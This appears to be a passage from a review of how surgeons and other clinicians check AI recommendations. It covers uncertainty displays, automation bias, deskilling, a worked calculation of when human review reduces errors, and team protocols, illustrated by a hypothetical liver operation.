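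Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ markedly from the training data. Software can measure how far a new scan's features are from those of the training scans, or run several separately trained models and measure how much their outputs differ. Researchers test such a detector by mixing cases that resemble the training data with cases that don't, and calculating how well its score separates them. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026), for example, uses scans with metal stents in blood vessels to test a model that had no stents in its training data. Metal clips from Mrs Brandt's bowel operation could likewise be missing from a liver model's training data.

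Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, explain that a single fixed model's confidence scores show how ambiguous a scene is for that model, not how closely the scene resembles its training data. A model could therefore give a high score to anatomy it has never processed. Running several models can help, but it multiplies the computation, which is a problem when labels have to keep up with a moving instrument.

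In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025), the robot's software compares its uncertainty before each movement with the level measured in familiar situations. If the difference is too large, it returns control to the surgeon. The test uses a 5% significance level, so even a well-calibrated version would return control in about one familiar situation in 20. The surgeon has to be ready to take over at any moment.

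An unfamiliar case is a reason for caution but doesn't prove there is an error. Errors can also occur in cases that look familiar, such as Mrs Brandt's old CT, which would pass as an ordinary liver scan.

### What surgeons made of the displays

Khan and colleagues asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five displays for software that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery, an operation at the base of the brain near the carotid arteries. Each display accompanied the same still image.

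| Display | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Map of certainty across each structure | 4.18 |
| Percentage certainty for each structure | 4.08 |
| Similarity of the scene to the training data | 3.80 |
| Similar training images | 3.68 |
| Heat map of influential areas | 3.62 |

The surgeons did not rank the heat map or the similar images significantly above an outline with no explanation. Many liked the certainty displays, but one asked whether 75% certainty was enough to drill next to a carotid artery. The researchers had drawn the displays by hand with invented values, so the study measured surgeons' preferences and did not test whether any display helped them find errors.

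A related randomised study, Hudson, Khan and colleagues' *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* (2026), gave some clinicians confidence labels and background on the model. When the AI performed worst, these clinicians trusted it less than those who saw only its outline, although their own outlines were not significantly more accurate. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, by contrast, an uncertainty display raised nine physicians' average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the extra trust went to accurate outlines.

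Surgeons have also begun to use certainty scores in live operations. In *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery*, the pituitary system ran in six of eight planned cases. Participants reported moderate trust in it, at 4.3 out of 7, and criticised its accuracy at the carotid arteries. A single certainty percentage for a whole artery is least helpful there, because it can average high certainty at the centre with low certainty at the edge.

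## How clinicians can check AI recommendations

Explanations and certainty scores help patients only if clinicians make better decisions with them. In experiments, clinicians sometimes accept wrong AI advice and sometimes reject correct advice. A useful check has to help them reject wrong advice without also making them reject too much correct advice. Much of the evidence comes from outside surgery, often from written cases or stored images.

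### The ORACLE trial

The largest experiment on surgical patients took place inside the TECTONICS trial, in the same remote control tower in St Louis. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. For each operation, software randomly assigned a remote clinician to review either the patient's record alone or the record and a machine-learning model's predictions. The display showed the probability of death and of kidney injury, and listed the facts that contributed most. It left out confidence intervals because most clinicians in focus groups said these would be overwhelming. The clinician then rated each risk on a five-step scale, from very low to very high.

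*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports results for 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. It gives agreement with the model as a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Measure | With the model's predictions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury | 0.79 | 0.54 |
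| Clinicians' AUC for death | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| Clinicians' AUC for kidney injury | 0.734 | 0.688 |

The clinicians' predictions moved closer to the model's but did not become significantly more accurate. The trial does not rule out a benefit, because the confidence intervals for both outcomes include a gain in AUC of 0.07, which the researchers had chosen as the smallest worthwhile gain. For kidney injury, the interval runs from a loss of 0.003 to a gain of 0.091.

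The clinicians gained surprisingly little, given that the models had AUCs of about 0.9 for both outcomes in tests on stored records. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, a 2026 review, attributes the result to clinicians anchoring on their own predictions. Anchoring may be part of the explanation, but it fits poorly with the large rise in agreement on kidney injury. The models may also have been less accurate on live patients, and a five-step scale discards much of the detail in a percentage.

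Surgeons who saw MySurgeryRisk's predictions did not become significantly more accurate either. The same happened outside surgery in a trial of 50 doctors, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on complex written cases, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

### Two studies of surgeons

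*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. Because the surgeons worked through the conditions in this order, practice could explain part of the improvement.

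*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which cardiac surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex cases, then saw experts' reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% from unfavourable to favourable, apparently because they had at first accepted plausible but wrong reasoning. But some may simply have deferred to the experts, and rating an answer is different from treating a patient.

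### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Sánchez describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment shows that experience protects radiologists only partly, but an error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than they would meet in practice.

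A missing alert can also mislead clinicians. Ten British breast-screening readers worked with an AI tool that failed to flag certain cancers, and they found a median of only 39% of those cancers, compared with 71% when they worked alone. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors. A surgeon could similarly overlook a vessel that the software has not labelled.

Training may not solve the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it. In a separate experiment, the same wrong advice impaired doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

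Some apparent automation bias is coincidence, because doctors and AI can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared consultations in which doctors saw the AI's suggestion with consultations in which it was hidden. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) with the suggestion shown and 19 of 47 (40%) with it hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, but without the hidden condition, all 29 matches would have been attributed to the AI.

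Other clinicians trust AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists adopted the AI's correct advice in only 10% of the cases they had first judged wrongly, but kept their own correct answer in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A correct suggestion led them to fix a wrong first diagnosis in only 8%.

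The benefits of AI have been clearer where clinicians can easily check its output. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Sánchez suggests that such tools work well because they point to a particular spot that the radiologist can inspect. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes almost as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez's explanation is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, labels on visible anatomy would be more useful to surgeons than an overlay of a tumour deep in the liver, which they cannot check by eye.

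### Skill after routine AI use

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill when they use AI. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose centres had introduced AI that marks polyps on the video. They compared procedures that the endoscopists performed without AI before and after its introduction, 1,443 in total. The share of procedures in which the endoscopists found an adenoma, a polyp that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each period lasted only three months, and a change in the mix of patients could have contributed to the fall.

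A prospective trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

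| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group improved significantly while using AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly from the first phase to the last.

Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested endoscopists who were still using AI in other procedures, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested endoscopists after the AI had been removed, and suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their trial could also have missed a modest loss, since its results for experienced endoscopists are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. By the standard formula, a study needs about 1,370 procedures per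 phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. The experienced group had just over 1,000 per phase, and three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer in the last phase.

AI might help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six endoscopists. Colonoscopy is also mainly a search task, so the study cannot show whether a surgeon who relies on an overlay becomes worse at finding the edge of a liver tumour.

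### When review reduces errors

A human check can make results worse if the reviewer overturns too many correct recommendations. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, and 80 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of those but also overturns 3% of the 920 correct ones, which creates about 28 new errors. The total number of errors falls from 80 to about 68. If the reviewer instead overturns 6% of the correct ones, that creates about 55 new errors, and the total rises to about 95.

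Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right ones that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces errors only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

In the example, e is 0.08 and c is 0.5, so f must be below about 4.3%. In the Barrett's study, examiners made errors by disregarding correct suggestions in 16% of all cases. If the reviewer did the same in 160 of the 1,000 cases, there would be about 200 errors in total.

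The limit becomes stricter as the tool improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who corrected half of them but overturned 3% of the correct recommendations would leave about 39 errors, nearly double the 20 that would remain without review. A hospital that upgrades a tool therefore cannot assume that its old review procedure still helps.

Counting errors equally can also mislead. If overturning a right recommendation leads only to another scan, while a missed error is five times as harmful, the reviewer with 95 errors still reduces harm. Without review, the 80 errors cause 80 × 5 = 400 units of harm. With review, the 40 missed errors and 55 overturned right recommendations cause 40 × 5 + 55 = 255.

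Reviewers can do better by concentrating on doubtful cases. Suppose 80 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a reliable warning sign, such as an old input or low certainty, flags 200 that include 50 of the errors. If the reviewer corrects 25 of those errors and overturns 3% of the 150 correct recommendations, about 60 errors remain. That is fewer than would remain after reviewing all 1,000, and it takes a fifth of the work.

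### Checks for days, minutes and seconds

The best check depends on how soon the clinician has to act.

| Time available | What to check | Example for Mrs Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Local test results, the scan and the plan | Compare the tumour's outline with the newest CT and its report |
| Minutes | The patient's identity, the age and quality of the data, and the clinician's own view | Examine her before opening a risk score on the ward |
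| Seconds | A rule agreed beforehand, visible anatomy and a safe default | Stop cutting if the overlay no longer matches a landmark |

Few of these checks have been through trials. Most are expert advice or follow from how the tools work.

When there are days before the operation, the surgeon can find out how the tool performed at their own hospital and whether it was tested on patients like this one. For gallbladder surgery, O'Keeffe advises surgeons to use AI guidance only in the kind of operations it was tested on, which are planned ones without inflammation. In Mrs Brandt's case, the surgeon should look closely at the original images where the tumour meets the vein, because a small error matters more there than at the far side of the liver.

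A clinician with a few minutes can confirm that the data belongs to the right patient, that it is recent and that the sensor is working. Before opening a patient's infection score, a doctor could also examine the patient and write down whether infection seems unlikely, possible or likely. This records the doctor's judgement before the score can influence it. It does not work for unprompted alerts, because the doctor sees the AI's result first.

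The evidence for recording one's own view before seeing the AI's advice is weak. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment outside medicine, compared showing advice immediately with showing it after a first decision. How often people agreed with wrong advice did not differ significantly between the two, but there were few cases of wrong advice. Writing down a first view could also make clinicians reluctant to change it, as many of the dermatologists were. Writing down what evidence would change the decision might reduce that risk.

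With only seconds available, the surgeon needs a rule that the team has already agreed on. In gallbladder surgery, the rule could be to apply no clip until the surgeon can see that only two structures enter the gallbladder, whatever the display shows. Fluorescence imaging can help by using a dye that makes the bile ducts glow under near-infrared light. O'Keeffe calls it the best-validated way to clarify bile duct anatomy in a remote hospital.

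The safe default depends on the task. A surgeon who is unsure where a duct lies should usually stop cutting. If a vessel is bleeding, the surgeon has to control the bleeding first. An anaesthetist whose prediction tool fails should keep treating the patient's measured blood pressure.

### When the overlay and ultrasound disagree

If the overlay shows 5 millimetres between Mrs Brandt's tumour and the vein but ultrasound shows only 2, the surgeon stops cutting towards the vein. The surgeon then asks for the overlay to be hidden and repeats the ultrasound from another angle. Someone else reads out the date of the scan behind the overlay and the tumour's size in the latest radiology report. The surgeon also touches a visible landmark with the tracked pointer to check the registration.

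The way the ultrasound and the overlay disagree can suggest the cause. If ultrasound shows the tumour and the vein both 6 millimetres to the left of their positions on the overlay, but the same distance apart, the liver has probably moved or the registration has slipped. If the distance between them has changed, as it has here, the tumour may have grown, the outline may be wrong or the liver may have bent. A wrong scan date would suggest that the tumour has grown.

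The team should agree before surgery that a clear ultrasound image takes priority for measuring the distance to the vein, because it shows the liver as it is during the operation. If the image is unclear, neither source is good enough, and the surgeon could ask a radiologist or a second surgeon to look before continuing. Cutting further from the tumour is not always safe, because it removes more of a fatty liver or may damage the vein.

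The second source must not share the first one's input, because the same fault could then make both wrong. Ultrasound meets this requirement only if the surgeon uses the live image itself. Some navigation systems draw the CT model over the ultrasound image. The drawn tumour comes from the CT, so its agreement with the overlay doesn't show that the overlay is correct. A knocked reference frame could also cause errors in both the overlay and the probe's tracked position.

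A colleague's opinion can also depend on the same input as the opinion it is meant to check. A colleague who has just seen the overlay may look for the tumour where it was drawn. It is better to show them the ultrasound first, with the overlay hidden, and ask how far the tumour is from the vein.

### Team roles and records of overrides

These procedures work only if people know who will carry them out. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, a systematic review, reports that effective teams reduce anchoring and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes). However, none of the studies it included assessed whether AI reduces these biases. The arrangements below therefore apply general principles in a reasonable way, but they have not been tested as protocols for AI.

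Before Mrs Brandt's operation, the team could take two minutes to agree on these points:

- The surgeon states what the overlay is for, such as finding the tumour, and what it is not accurate enough to do.
- The person running the navigation system reads out the date of the scan and watches for lost tracking or an old image.
- The anaesthetist states the expected blood loss and what would change that estimate.
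- Everyone agrees which finding will end the use of the overlay, and how the operation will continue without it.

Anyone in the room should be able to call for a pause. A nurse may be the only person to notice that the date on the screen is eight weeks old. The surgeon still decides what to do next, but should answer the concern before cutting again.

According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, surgeons may increasingly have to document AI's role in their decisions and justify overrides, which are decisions to act against a system's recommendation. Sánchez cites an ethicist's advice to also record reasons for accepting a recommendation, beyond the fact that the system produced it. Recording these reasons matters for safety because a log of overrides alone would omit the cases in which everyone accepted a wrong answer.

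A useful entry for Mrs Brandt would give the software version, the scan date, the two distances, the surgeon's decision and the reason for it. Staff would later add the pathologist's measurement of the healthy tissue around the tumour. The form can be shorter for a risk score. On ORACLE's form, clinicians stated whether the prediction agreed with their previous opinion and whether it had changed their mind.

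Sánchez proposes that hospitals evaluate override rates as a safety indicator, but a rate means little without data on outcomes. In the earlier example, the first reviewer overrode about 68 of 1,000 recommendations and left 68 errors. Another reviewer could also override 68 but correct only 10 errors and overturn 58 correct recommendations, leaving 128 errors. A rate near zero may mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

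Hospitals also have a role in these checks. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from SAGES, an American society of surgeons, calls for formal approval of the clinicians who use AI, continued monitoring and a clear response to incidents. It also advises hospitals to examine what kinds of error a tool makes, not just how many. If two tools each miss 5% of vessels, one that misses only tiny branches is safer than one that misses large veins.

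### Practising without AI

Surgeons need to keep the skills they would use when the AI is wrong or unavailable. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes that trainers test whether trainees perform as well when the guidance is removed. For example, a trainee could mark the vein and the tumour on an ultrasound image before seeing the AI's outline. During an operation, the AI could run with its display hidden, and the surgeon and trainee could watch the video afterwards to compare the AI's labels with their own decisions.

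Loss of skill is hard to measure in one person. If an endoscopist's true detection rate stays at 30%, the rates in two sets of 100 procedures can differ by 13 percentage points by chance. In the Norwegian trial, six endoscopists had lower rates after using AI, five had higher rates and two were unchanged, which shows no clear trend. Departments can pool their results to look for a general decline, and assess individuals by direct observation.

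Practising without AI also has a drawback if the tool helps patients. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps with it, so they could miss some when it is switched off. Trainees can practise with less risk on simulators and recorded cases, or with a senior colleague in the room.

### What to tell the patient

Hashimoto and colleagues advise surgeons to explain to patients what the AI does, what could go wrong, how the surgeon will check it and what the alternatives are. Surgeons should also disclose their training and experience with the system. Patients may otherwise expect an operation free of errors, or fear that a machine will perform it.

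Mrs Brandt's surgeon could tell her that software will show the tumour's expected position, that this position may be several millimetres out, and that the surgeon will check it with ultrasound. If the hospital uses the Hypotension Prediction Index, an honest explanation would include the large trial that found no significant reduction in complications. Telling her this respects her right to decide, but it does not make the tools safer, and clinicians still have to check them.

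### Whether anyone can supervise AI in real time

A serious objection is that surgeons cannot supervise every output. Software that labels one frame per second produces 7,200 results in a two-hour operation, and a surgeon who tried to check them all would have little attention left for the patient. Lopes and colleagues also point out that surgical decisions often unfold in seconds, such as when identifying a critical vessel or responding to sudden bleeding.

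Surgeons cannot check every AI output, but most outputs lead to no action. They can concentrate on the few moments before an irreversible step, such as clipping a duct or dividing a large vein, when they look at the anatomy directly and use a second source if in doubt. Software can continuously check simpler things, such as whether an image is old or the tracking has failed, and remove the guidance when a limit is crossed.

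If the AI fails to label a vessel, the surgeon may not realise that an irreversible step has begun. The breast-screening study suggests that people search less effectively when they expect software to alert them. The surgeon therefore has to search for vessels before every cut near a danger area, whether or not the screen shows one. A tool that is safe only when someone checks its every output in real time is not ready to guide an operation.
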